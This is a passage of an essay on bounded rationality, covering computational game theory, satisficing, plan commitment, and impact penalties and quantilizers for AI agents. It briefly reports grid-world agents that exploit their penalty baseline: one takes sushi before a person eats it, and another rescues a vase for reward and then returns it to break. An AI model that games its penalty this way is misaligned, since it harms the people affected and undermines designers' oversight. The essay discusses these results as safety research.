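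The usual solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a choice for each player such that no player would gain by changing only their own choice. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has one, if the players may randomise. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, playing each move one time in three.

Halpern and Pass change rock-paper-scissors only by subtracting 1 from a player's payoff if their program always makes the same move, and 2 if it randomises. Against an opponent who randomises evenly, every move breaks even on average, so a player who randomises ends up with −2 and a player who always plays rock ends up with −1. Whatever the opponent does, always playing some particular move is better than randomising. But if one player always plays rock, the other should always play paper, then the first should switch to scissors,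 and so on. The game therefore has no equilibrium, because although there is a best program against each opponent, no two programs are best against each other.

Making the first 10,000 steps of computation free doesn't restore the equilibrium. A program that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can't produce a probability of exactly one third, only multiples of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. It can produce one third by tossing twice, assigning a move to each of three results and tossing again on the fourth, but then no fixed number of steps is always enough. This second case matters much less in practice, because after 10,000 tosses the chance of still being undecided is so small that a rival could gain almost nothing from it. Halpern and Pass accept such near-equilibria as useful guidance.

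They also prove that an equilibrium exists whenever randomising is free, and *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) adds the condition that a machine can compute all the relevant probabilities. Icard wonders when random bits would have an opportunity cost but time and memory would not. The cost is plausible for human players, since people find it hard to behave randomly.

Other limits can have the same effect. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2011) considers agents that learn the best response to one another. If these agents settle, they have reached an equilibrium, so they can't settle when their limits have removed every equilibrium. Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards, has this problem in many games because it produces only fixed choices in each situation. The paper also identifies three classes of games and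 limits in which equilibria still exist, so not all limited agents have this problem.

### Cooperation between players with little memory

Sometimes a limit helps everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other −5. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Players without limits defect in every round even if they play 100, because both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the 99th, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

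Now suppose each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that makes one move in each state and changes state according to the other player's last move. The strategy "tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, which takes two states. Against tit for tat, defecting helps only in the final round, where it gains 2. Defecting earlier brings retaliation that loses the player more than the defection gained. But to cooperate 99 times and then defect, an automaton has to count the rounds, which takes 100 states. If both players have at most 99 states, neither can do better against tit for tat than by using it too, and two players who use it cooperate throughout.

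Abraham Neyman stated a much stronger theorem in 1985, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis published a proof in 1994. As Russell and Subramanian report it, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Automata of that size can easily count to 100. Halpern and Pass object that these equilibria don't explain why ordinary people cooperate, because the strategies are complicated and need large automata. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

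Instead of capping memory as Neyman did, Halpern and Pass subtract points for using it. They also assume that players care less about later rounds. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, the 2 points gained by defecting in round 100 are worth about 0.012 at the start, so even a tiny deduction for the memory needed to count rounds makes the defection unprofitable. Tit for tat is then an equilibrium in a long enough game.

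However, the charge must not apply to tit for tat itself. Icard gives an endless version of the game, with slightly different payoffs, in which each state in a player's program subtracts 1 from that player's total. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 12 and lose 2 for their two states, leaving 10. A player who switches to unconditional cooperation still earns 12, because the retaliation state was never used, and loses only 1, leaving 11. But the other player can then defect every time and finish with 15, so there is no equilibrium in which both always cooperate. There is still one in which both defect once at the start and cooperate afterwards, which leaves each with 8. The opening defection lowers their payoffs, but it ensures that both players need their second state.

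So a cap on memory can protect cooperation where a penalty per unit of memory undermines it, though both limit the same resource. Experiments with groups of real agents are needed to test whether they behave this way.

### Who pays for the search

The mail sorter's program takes little computation to run because somebody else has already found it. Russell and Subramanian's dynamic programming takes a modest amount of work, proportional to the square of the number of networks times their total running time. They also cite an unpublished result by John Binder that any method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case if it can only look up the deadline probabilities one at a time. Icard notes that for larger classes of programs, finding the best one is often as hard as the task itself.

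A designer who lacks the figures can let the machine learn them. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned network comes within 0.01 of the best possible for its running time, and the estimates of quality are within 0.005, the finished program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02, with high probability. But the learning algorithm is not part of the agent, so *V* doesn't include the training examples or computation that the algorithm uses. Halpern and Pass also say explicitly that their model leaves out the work of finding the best machine. They assume that the players have enough experience to know which one it is. A modeller can count the difficulty of finding a program as part of its complexity, as Halpern and colleagues suggest, but then has to know how difficult the program was to find.

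Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, distinguishes the work of using a capability from the work of acquiring it. One example is a neural network that plays strong chess without searching ahead. It learned from move values that a conventional chess engine had found by searching. The network now needs little computation for each move, but only because of a great deal of earlier work. Whether that work counts depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the system, and Sunehag asks only that the boundary stay the same throughout a comparison.

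A long search for a program can be worthwhile if the agent uses the program often enough, as with a table of rules computed in advance. But any estimate of total electricity use should still include the search. Russell and Subramanian expect that an agent whose program is too small to cover everything it may meet will have to keep rewriting itself, and then the search continues to use resources while the agent operates.

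### Forty copies of the same planner

Running a program in many places is the obvious way to spread the computation used to find it over more uses, but each copy's environment then includes the other copies.

Suppose forty firms each send one van across the valley every morning. The main road takes 30 minutes, and the village street takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every van on it. When a planner is tested by itself, the street takes 11 minutes, so the planner always chooses it. If all forty firms install that planner, every van takes 50 minutes.

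No fixed choice works well here, because copies that receive the same traffic report and follow the same fixed rule all take the same road. The best such rule sends every van down the main road. A planner that picks the village street at random, with a one-in-four chance each morning, does better. On average about ten vans use the street, and the mean journey takes 27.7 minutes. A dispatcher in charge of all forty vans could send exactly ten down the street and reduce the mean to 27.5 minutes. Independent random choices achieve most of the possible gain, provided randomising takes few resources. Sunehag would also count the dispatcher's work, since he includes coordination in the total work of a collective and notes that a group may need more coordination than a single system with the same resources.

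But the one-in-four planner isn't the best program for any single firm. If the other 39 use it, a firm that uses the village street every day instead cuts its own journey to under 21 minutes. More firms will then switch, until about half the vans use the street. At that point both routes take 30 minutes, so the street saves nobody any time.

Which program is bounded optimal depends on what the designer puts into *E*. The best planner always takes the street if she holds the other firms' programs fixed, but randomises if she assumes that all forty firms will install whatever she writes. Russell and Subramanian's definition is compatible with either assumption, but their method of averaging over environments with fixed probabilities fits only the first, because under the second the environment changes with the program. Neither calculation includes the effects on people who live on the street.

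## Stopping at good enough and keeping to plans

The parcel firm could also give its planner a much simpler instruction, such as "accept the first round you find that delivers everything by noon". This is satisficing, which Simon proposed. The planner never estimates the value of a computation, and the designer doesn't have to search for the best program.

### Aspiration levels

Simon's 1955 paper describes someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price. Simon called this kind of standard an aspiration level. With it, the seller can judge an offer without predicting the best one the market will ever produce. Similarly, a chess player can look for a good move without looking for the best one.

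An aspiration level amounts to scoring every outcome 1 if it meets the level and 0 if it doesn't, but real standards are rarely that sharp. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, allow the scores to differ from 1 and 0 by up to a tolerance ε. They prove that if ε is below one half, the scores still fit only one aspiration level. If they fitted two, an outcome between the two levels would need a score within ε of both 0 and 1, which is impossible. This result justifies using an imprecise standard, but it doesn't help anyone decide where to set it.

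Simon suggested that an agent's standard for a good enough option changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He offered this as a vague principle, but it helps the agent avoid both accepting nearly anything and holding out for something that doesn't exist.

### The value of another look

Economists can calculate the right level in one simple model. Suppose the parcel firm needs an extra driver for the afternoon, and its planner asks for quotes one at a time. Each quote costs £2 to obtain and is equally likely to save the firm any amount from nothing to £100. The planner can still accept an earlier quote after asking for more.

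Measure the savings on a scale from 0 to 1, write *R* for the best quote so far and *c* for the cost of a look. The next quote beats *R* with probability 1 − *R*, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − *R*)/2 on average. Another look is therefore worth (1 − *R*)²/2 before its cost, and the planner should stop at the *R* for which

*c* = (1 − *R*)²/2

At £2 a quote, *c* is 0.02 and *R* is 0.8, so the planner should take the first quote that saves at least £80. One quote in five saves that much, so the planner expects to ask for five. At £8 a quote, *c* is 0.08, *R* falls to 0.6 and the expected number of quotes to 2.5. Unlike in the two-villages example, looking one step ahead is enough here, because another quote never becomes more valuable as the search goes on.

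The planner doesn't have to get the level exactly right:

| Accepts the first quote that saves at least | Quotes needed, on average | Average saving after paying £2 a quote |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 2 | £71 |
| £60 | 2.5 | £75 |
| £70 | 3.3 | £78 |
| **£80** | **5** | **£80** |
| £90 | 10 | £75 |
| £95 | 20 | £57.50 |
| £99 | 100 | a loss of £100.50 |

Any level from £60 to £90 gives at least £75. Outside that range, aiming too high costs much more than aiming too low, which is a reason to prefer a modest standard when in doubt.

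### Is satisficing only optimising with search costs?

In this model, the best policy is to take the first option above a fixed level, so a satisficer who sets the right level is optimising with the cost of searching included. Some economists conclude that Simon's idea adds nothing to the standard theory.

But to use the formula, the planner must know how the quotes are distributed. Suppose that this afternoon no driver offers a saving above £70. A planner that holds out for £80 will go on asking for ever. If it instead lowers the minimum saving it will accept by £5 after every unsuccessful quote, it ends up about £50 better off on average, while a planner that knew the true range would make £53. If savings do run up to £100, the same rule makes about £76, against £80 for the ideal policy. The £5 step is a guess, and a bad guess would do worse, but here the planner gives up only a few pounds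 in either case, without knowing which case it is in.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues go further and claim that a simple rule can be more accurate than a method that uses all the information. One of their rules, "take the best", is for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. To guess which of two delivery rounds will take longer, for example, the planner would first compare them on the feature that has been the most reliable guide in the past, perhaps the number of stops. If the rounds differ on that feature, the planner decides on it alone; otherwise it goes on to the next most reliable one.

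Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, tried this on 20 real data sets, on subjects from school drop-out rates to the fertility of fish. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Features looked up, on average | Right on the data used to set it up | Right on new data |
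|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting the features for each side | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives every feature its own weight. It fits the old data best but predicts the new data worst. With few examples, some of its weights reflect accidents of the sample, which the take-the-best heuristic has less freedom to fit.

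The result undermines the assumption that a short cut always makes an agent less accurate. It doesn't show that simple rules are better in general, because the margin is three percentage points and a larger sample would give regression more reliable weights. The 2.4 figure also leaves out the work of ranking the features by reliability, which somebody has to do beforehand. A designer looking for the best program for a machine may well end up with a rule like this one. Satisficing and bounded optimality would then lead to the same program and differ only in the justification for it.

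### Plans as filters

An agent with many decisions to make can also save effort by not reopening the ones it has already made. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) design an agent around this idea in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They worry that the world changes while the agent deliberates, so the assumptions behind a long deliberation may no longer be true by the time it ends.

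Suppose the planner has decided to deliver a hospital's parcels by ten. It then has to work out which van to send and by which road, and the decision rules out any option that would make the delivery late. The planner can leave the choice of road until the van is loaded, since details fixed hours ahead tend to go out of date, but it has to settle each remaining step in time to carry it out.

New options arise when the agent looks for ways to complete its plans, or when it notices a change in the world. A compatibility filter compares each option with the existing plans, and the agent normally weighs only the options that fit. This saves effort only if comparing takes much less computation than weighing, so the filter might check only whether two jobs overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept a filter that sometimes lets through options that conflict with the plans and sometimes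 rejects options that fit.

Some news is too important to filter out, so a second mechanism, the filter override, lists conditions under which the agent will still consider an option that is incompatible with its plans. For example, the planner should reconsider the hospital route if a bridge on it closes.

In the paper's example, a robot called Rosie repairs computer equipment and sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty terminal. In one version, Rosie finds that somebody has turned the contrast off. Reconsidering is worthwhile, because turning a knob is far easier than fitting a tube. In another, the old tube turns out to be repairable, and Rosie repairs it after a complicated comparison. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but Rosie would have done better still to skip the comparison, fit the new tube and move on to its next job. In a third, Rosie ignores a spare tube slightly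 better than the one it brought. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much other work the comparison would have delayed.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an option incompatible with its plan makes it reconsider, and bold when it carries on regardless. No override, or rule for triggering reconsideration, can make an agent cautious only when caution is useful, because an agent that could tell in advance which reconsiderations would lead to a worthwhile change might as well make the change without reconsidering.

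The designer therefore has to tune the override to what is usually at stake. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should stop and think whenever there is an alternative to using one. If one spare tube is much like another, it should ignore the alternatives. Both policies will sometimes be wrong, and an agent that deliberates needlessly less often will miss better options more often. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might eventually tune the override itself, becoming bolder after too much fruitless deliberation and more cautious after too many missed opportunities. Simon's aspiration level adjusts in a similar way.

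### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Experiments can help show how bold an agent should be. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world built for such experiments. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and scoring points by filling holes with tiles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent their time re-examining plans that were still good. When it changed rapidly, the cautious agents tended to do better, since a bold agent would keep heading for a hole that had already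 disappeared.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the study in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also needed fuel and earned more for putting a tile in a hole of the same shape. She tested fourteen degrees of commitment at eleven rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it perceived, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan.

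The most committed agent scored higher on average throughout. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. It grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack explains that in a slow world few new options turn up and there is time to consider them all, so filtering saves little. As the pace increases, there are more options to filter out and less time to consider them. At a still faster pace, the agent completes only a small share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. She also found that extra commitment stopped helping past a certain point.

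Pollack presents her results as a replication, and they do replicate the main finding that commitment can benefit an agent. The two studies agree less when the world changes quickly, where her cautious agents never did better than the more committed ones. Her agents used a different version of the filter and of the world, which may fully explain the difference. I would not draw a general rule about fast environments from either study, and Pollack herself describes the Tileworld as highly artificial.

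### Why there may be no best plan to aim at

Keeping to a plan raises the question of how good the plan has to be in the first place. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argues that an agent in the real world can't aim for the best one. (He is no relation of the Tileworld's Martha Pollack; even the spelling differs.)

His argument starts from the fact that an agent can nearly always extend a plan. Suppose a planner can send a van by the north road, which is worth £60, or by the south road, which is worth £50. The northern plan looks better until the planner adds a return load worth £15 to the southern plan, which brings it to £65. Adding the return load to the northern plan brings that to £75, but some longer southern plan will be worth even more. So if a plan is acceptable only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, no plan is acceptable.

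Pollock argues that agents can't solve this problem by comparing only complete plans, which cover everything an agent will ever do and so leave nothing to add, because no real agent could construct one. An agent that distinguishes situations by just 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. For comparison, he cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

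A large number of possibilities doesn't always make the best plan hard to find, as one of Pollock's own examples shows. A table holds 300 blocks, and a robot arm earns $100 for each block it removes. Each attempt costs $2. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. With 300 attempts allowed, people see at once that they should try each block once, although the table has far too many possible states to list. But Pollock argues that an agent with open-ended tasks can't count on the best plan being this easy to find.

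He proposes "locally global planning" instead. The agent makes small plans for particular goals and merges those it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan. Because plans can interfere with one another, it judges a new plan by its effect on the master plan's expected value. A cheap refuelling stop across town, for example, is a bad idea if it makes the van late for the hospital. The master plan also stays manageable, since thirty ten-step plans contain only 300 instructions in total. The agent never finishes this process, but works with a good master plan and improves it whenever it finds a way to.

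Someone who defends optimising could answer that the planner can still pick the best of the options it has thought of, and add the return load to both roads before comparing them. That works for two roads and a return load, and it may be all that most engineers mean by optimising. But the defender then gives up the claim that the chosen plan is the best there is, which is the claim Pollock argued against.

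### What "good enough" leaves out

A satisficer usually deliberates less than an agent that insists on the best option, but its standard doesn't similarly reduce the resources its actions use. Suppose that rounds that deliver everything by noon use between 40 and 80 litres of diesel, with every amount equally likely. A planner that takes the first such round it finds will use 60 litres on average. If it found five and chose the one that used the least diesel, it would average about 47, but the instruction to deliver by noon gives it no reason to look for the other four. Agents called quantilizers choose at random among the better options, but this wouldn't by itself favour rounds that use less diesel either.

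The firm can add diesel to the standard and ask for delivery by noon on at most 50 litres. Average use then falls to 45 litres. But only a quarter of the rounds that met the old standard also meet the new one, so on average the planner has to find four rounds that meet the old standard before it can stop. If server time is expensive, the firm may prefer to use the extra diesel. A limit on diesel also doesn't help the residents of the village street, who would need a separate standard.

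Keeping to plans can help or harm other people. In the example of the forty firms, suppose ten vans are due to use the village street and thirty the main road, and a report says that the street is taking 20 minutes and the main road 30. If the thirty main-road planners are cautious, they may all reconsider at once and switch to the street, and then every van takes 50 minutes. Bold planners would have kept to their routes, and the average would have stayed at 27.5 minutes. But if all forty had started out with plans for the street, bold planners would have stayed there, at 50 minutes each. The Tileworld experiments can't show which effect matters more, because each run had a single agent, with no rivals for its holes or fuel.

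## Charging the agent for changing the world

The planner that must deliver by noon on at most 50 litres of diesel will still send a van across a soft verge, because its standard covers only time and diesel. Several researchers propose a more general remedy, charging the agent for acting as well as for thinking. They measure the charge relative to default behaviour, meaning what the agent would do, or what would happen, if it did not intervene.

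### Acting without being asked

An agent often has to choose between acting and waiting without knowing whether anyone wants it to act. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a rule for making this choice in LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and predicted whether a message called for an appointment. It learned from about a thousand messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When its confidence was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in the appointment details.

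The rule needs four utilities, for acting and for waiting, when the user wants the appointment and when he doesn't. Let *G* be how much better acting is than waiting if he wants it, and *L* how much worse if he doesn't. If *p* is the probability that he wants it, acting gains *pG* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*L*, so the program should act when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 4 and a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.2, so the program should open the calendar even if it will be wrong nearly four times in five.

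The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar then annoys him more. It falls when he is in a hurry, because making him wait for help he wants does more harm. Horvitz also found that users preferred to spend longer on long messages before accepting help, so he had LookOut wait longer before offering help with them.

LookOut can also ask first. Suppose asking is worth 3.5 if the user wants the appointment (slightly less than booking it straight away) and −0.25 if he doesn't. The program should then wait if *p* is below about 0.07, ask if it is between 0.07 and 0.6, and book the appointment without asking if it is higher.

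All these utilities are the user's. Suppose every appointment also lowers a colleague's utility by 1, because it breaks up her afternoon. For the two of them together, the gain from a wanted appointment falls to 3, the loss from an unwanted one rises to 2, and the threshold for acting rather than waiting doubles to 0.4. If *p* is 0.3, a program that compares acting and waiting for the user alone will book the appointment, which raises his utility by 0.5 on average and lowers hers by 1. Counting her loss also widens the range of *p* in which asking is the best choice, to between about 0.09 and 0.78.

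### A price on departing from the default

The threshold rule switches from never acting to always acting at a single probability. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, instead charge the agent for how far it shifts its own probabilities. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability that the agent takes action *x* by default, and *p*(*x*) the probability after it has considered the utilities *U*(*x*). The agent chooses *p* to maximise

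Σ *p*(*x*) *U*(*x*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the agent keeps to its default and positive otherwise. A larger β reduces the penalty for departing from the default.

Suppose the parcel firm's planner by default waits for more orders with probability 0.9 and dispatches a van with probability 0.1, and that waiting is worth 0 and dispatching 1. Call the new chance of dispatching *p*. Raising *p* a little adds utility at a rate of 1, and it adds to the charge at a rate of (1/β) log[9*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The best *p* is where the two rates are equal:

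*p*/(1 − *p*) = (1/9) · e^β

So the planner starts with default odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by e^β.

| β | Chance of dispatching | Charge | Expected utility after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

With more options, the solution has the same form, with *p*(*x*) proportional to *p*₀(*x*) · e^(β*U*(*x*)). As β approaches zero, the agent follows its default, and as β grows, it approaches the perfect chooser, who always takes the best action.

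Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down the possibilities: it depends only on probabilities, it is higher for less likely results, and the costs of successive steps add up. If halving the possibilities costs 1, halving them again must cost another 1, and only a logarithm has this property. Icard reports that the economists Mattsson and Weibull had proposed the same cost in 2002, for similar reasons.

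They assume that swapping the labels on the actions leaves the cost unchanged. That is reasonable for the effort of deciding, but a poor assumption about intervention costs. If the planner by default telephones a customer one time in ten and sends forty vans through the village one time in ten, the charge for making either action certain is the same. The residents' losses therefore have to be included in *U*, as they would be without the charge.

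*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) uses the same divergence to penalize an agent for controlling a physical system. The default is the system's "passive dynamics", what it does when nobody controls it. In one example, the agent receives a penalty of 1 if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The agent can bias the coin, but the divergence from a fair coin is added to the penalty. The average penalty is 0.5 if the agent leaves the coin alone and 0.69 if it forces tails every time. The best policy reduces the chance of heads only to 0.27, for an average total of 0.38.

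Charging the agent this way turns a hard planning problem into a set of linear equations, which are easier to solve. Todorov used this method to approximate the shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers. It was about five times as fast as exact dynamic programming, and rounding its answers down gave the correct path lengths. An agent charged this way for acting may therefore need less deliberation. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* applies the same idea in psychology, charging the agent for departing from a default policy.

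But the charge doesn't directly measure deliberation. A planner that ends up with its default probabilities incurs no charge, even after hours of computation. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) leaves the relation between the charge and computing time or memory to future work. Whether the charge measures energy is a separate dispute. Csaky's working draft, *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), rewards an agent for learning to predict its surroundings and charges it separately for observing, acting, computing and keeping things in memory. The charge for acting might be the energy it takes.

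### Penalties for lost options

A penalty can also depend on the state in which the agent leaves the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with a robot whose shortest path runs through a vase. The designer could forbid breaking vases, but she can't list everything a robot might break. She also can't forbid every irreversible change, because a robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs. They therefore subtract a general penalty from the reward *r* for the task:

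*r* − λ · *d*(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state the designer compares the current state with, *d* measures how much worse the current state is by some standard, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If breaking a vase and breaking an egg each carry a penalty of 5, a robot will walk round the vase when breaking it would save only a second, because that second is worth less than 5. But it will break the egg to make an omelette worth 50.

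Their own measure, relative reachability, counts the options the agent has lost:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max[*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0]

In the simplest version, *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, *R* also falls as the number of steps needed increases. Breaking the only vase puts every state with a whole vase out of reach. If those are half of all states, *d* is 0.5.

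Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the best score it could still achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and let *a*₀ be doing nothing. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, restate it, the agent's reward for *a* is

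*r*(*a*) − λ · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*a*₀)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*a*₀)

Suppose a van can cross a soft field, worth 3 to the firm, or go round by road, worth 2.5. The other goals are later trips to the mill and to the church, and having every van home by six. If the van waits, it could score 10, 10 and 20 on these goals. Crossing the field ruts the track to the mill and reduces the possible scores to 4, 10 and 18, a total change of 8 out of 40, or 0.2. Taking the road reduces them to 10, 10 and 19, a change of 0.025. The planner takes the road if λ is above about 2.9 and the field if it is below.

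The other goals need not be well chosen. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent act cautiously and effectively in small simulated worlds. Overman and Bayati explain that an action that changes how well the agent can achieve many goals probably also affects the goal the designer intended.

Both measures, however, are based on what the agent could still do, so they include other people's losses only if those losses affect the agent's options. The farmer benefits from the penalty because the rutted track also hinders the van. If the van wakes the whole village at five in the morning, the planner still has the same options, so it may receive no penalty.

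### What the tests found

Krakovna and colleagues tried the penalties in three small grid worlds. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. In the second, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. In the third, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer path leaves the box where the agent can move it back.

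They compared three baselines. With the starting state as the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a loss, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. With inaction as the baseline, the agent compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The vase would be broken in that world, so the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

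The "stepwise inaction" baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt, so putting the vase back doesn't reduce the penalty. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent places it on a belt, the agent compares the futures that would follow with and without that action if it did nothing from then on.

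| Measure and baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the agent get back to the baseline? Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |

The table uses the discounted versions. The measure in the last row fails the box test because either way of moving the box makes it impossible to restore the exact baseline, so both moves get the maximum penalty. Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passes all three tests.

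These results are better evidence of the harm bad penalties do than of the benefits of good ones. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box. Only the box test shows a penalty preventing much damage. In the other two, the main danger came from the penalty itself. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of λ and kept the one that did best on a score that included safety and was hidden from the agent, which designers outside the laboratory will seldom have.

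The penalties also add to the agent's computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a million states requires a trillion comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues say this isn't practical beyond grid worlds and suggest using a representative sample of states.

Overman and Bayati address both the choice of λ and the computation. They replace the *Q*ᵢ with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models or simple checks, and adjust λ after each action:

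new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.95 and a good one lowers it by 0.05, so it takes nineteen good outcomes to undo one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays within the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as a high enough λ would make the agent safe. In their tests on coding tasks and games, the measured rates came close to the targets. Somebody still has to observe each loss, so the village's lost sleep affects λ only if the residents can report it.

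### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, limits the damage without measuring it. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as an agent that takes an action from the top quantile instead of the best action. The designer first needs a default distribution over actions, such as the rounds an experienced dispatcher would choose. The agent ranks these rounds by utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random, weighted by default probability.

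Keeping only a fraction *q* makes each surviving round at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) · expected cost under the default

If the dispatcher's rounds do £2 of damage to verges on average, a planner that chooses from the best tenth will do at most £20 of damage on average. The average reaches £20 only if all the damage comes from rounds in that top tenth. If damage is unrelated to how good a round is for the firm, the average stays at £2. The bound holds even for damage that nobody has measured or thought of, a guarantee that neither a price nor an impact penalty can provide.

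A smaller *q* gives the firm better rounds but weakens the guarantee for everybody else. When *q* is 0.01, the limit is £200, and a planner that always takes the single best round may have no useful limit. In the earlier example, where the default is to dispatch one time in ten, a planner with *q* = 0.2 would dispatch half the time, since dispatching makes up half of the best fifth.

### Which default?

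A penalty measured from a default is only as sensible as the default. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the default is to do nothing, the car crashes at the next bend. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have spilt it anyway. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but add that such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

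A firm's past behaviour is easier to observe, but using it as the default lets the firm continue that behaviour without penalty. If last year's rounds burned 2,000 litres of diesel a week, a planner that repeats them incurs no penalty, while a rival that used 1,000 litres would be penalised for moving to the same rounds.

Such a default can also discourage improvements. Suppose the planner by default sends a diesel van nine times in ten and an electric one otherwise, and the electric van is better by 1 even by the firm's own measure. At β = 1, the calculation is the same as for waiting and dispatching, and the planner uses the electric van only 23% of the time.

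Rare actions are another difficulty. Todorov forbids any action that has zero probability under the passive dynamics. That is sensible in physics, where it stops the agent from jumping straight to its goal. But if a firm bases its default on a year of ordinary mornings, the planner may be unable to recall every van during a flood, however large the benefit.

The best reply is for the designer to choose the default deliberately, instead of using whatever happens when the agent is off or whatever the agent did last year. She can give some probability to every action she might ever want and make "ask the dispatcher" the conservative option. This works well enough when the agent has a narrow job and its designer knows what a safe pause looks like. But it gives up much of the generality that made impact penalties attractive, because the designer again has to judge what is acceptable in each setting.

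### When waiting does the harm

Suppose a box of vaccines is getting warm in the parcel firm's yard. If the planner leaves it there, a penalty measured against doing nothing is zero, because the vaccines would have spoiled without the planner anyway. Horvitz's rule can avoid this problem because one of its four utilities is for waiting when somebody wanted action. If waiting would ruin £500 of vaccines and a wasted trip costs £20, the planner should send the van whenever the chance that the hospital needs the vaccines is above 4%.

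Defenders of impact penalties can answer that the task reward should cover the good the agent is supposed to do. The grid-world agent, for example, rescues the vase because it earns 50 for doing so. But this works only for harms the designer anticipated, and the penalty was meant to address unanticipated harms.

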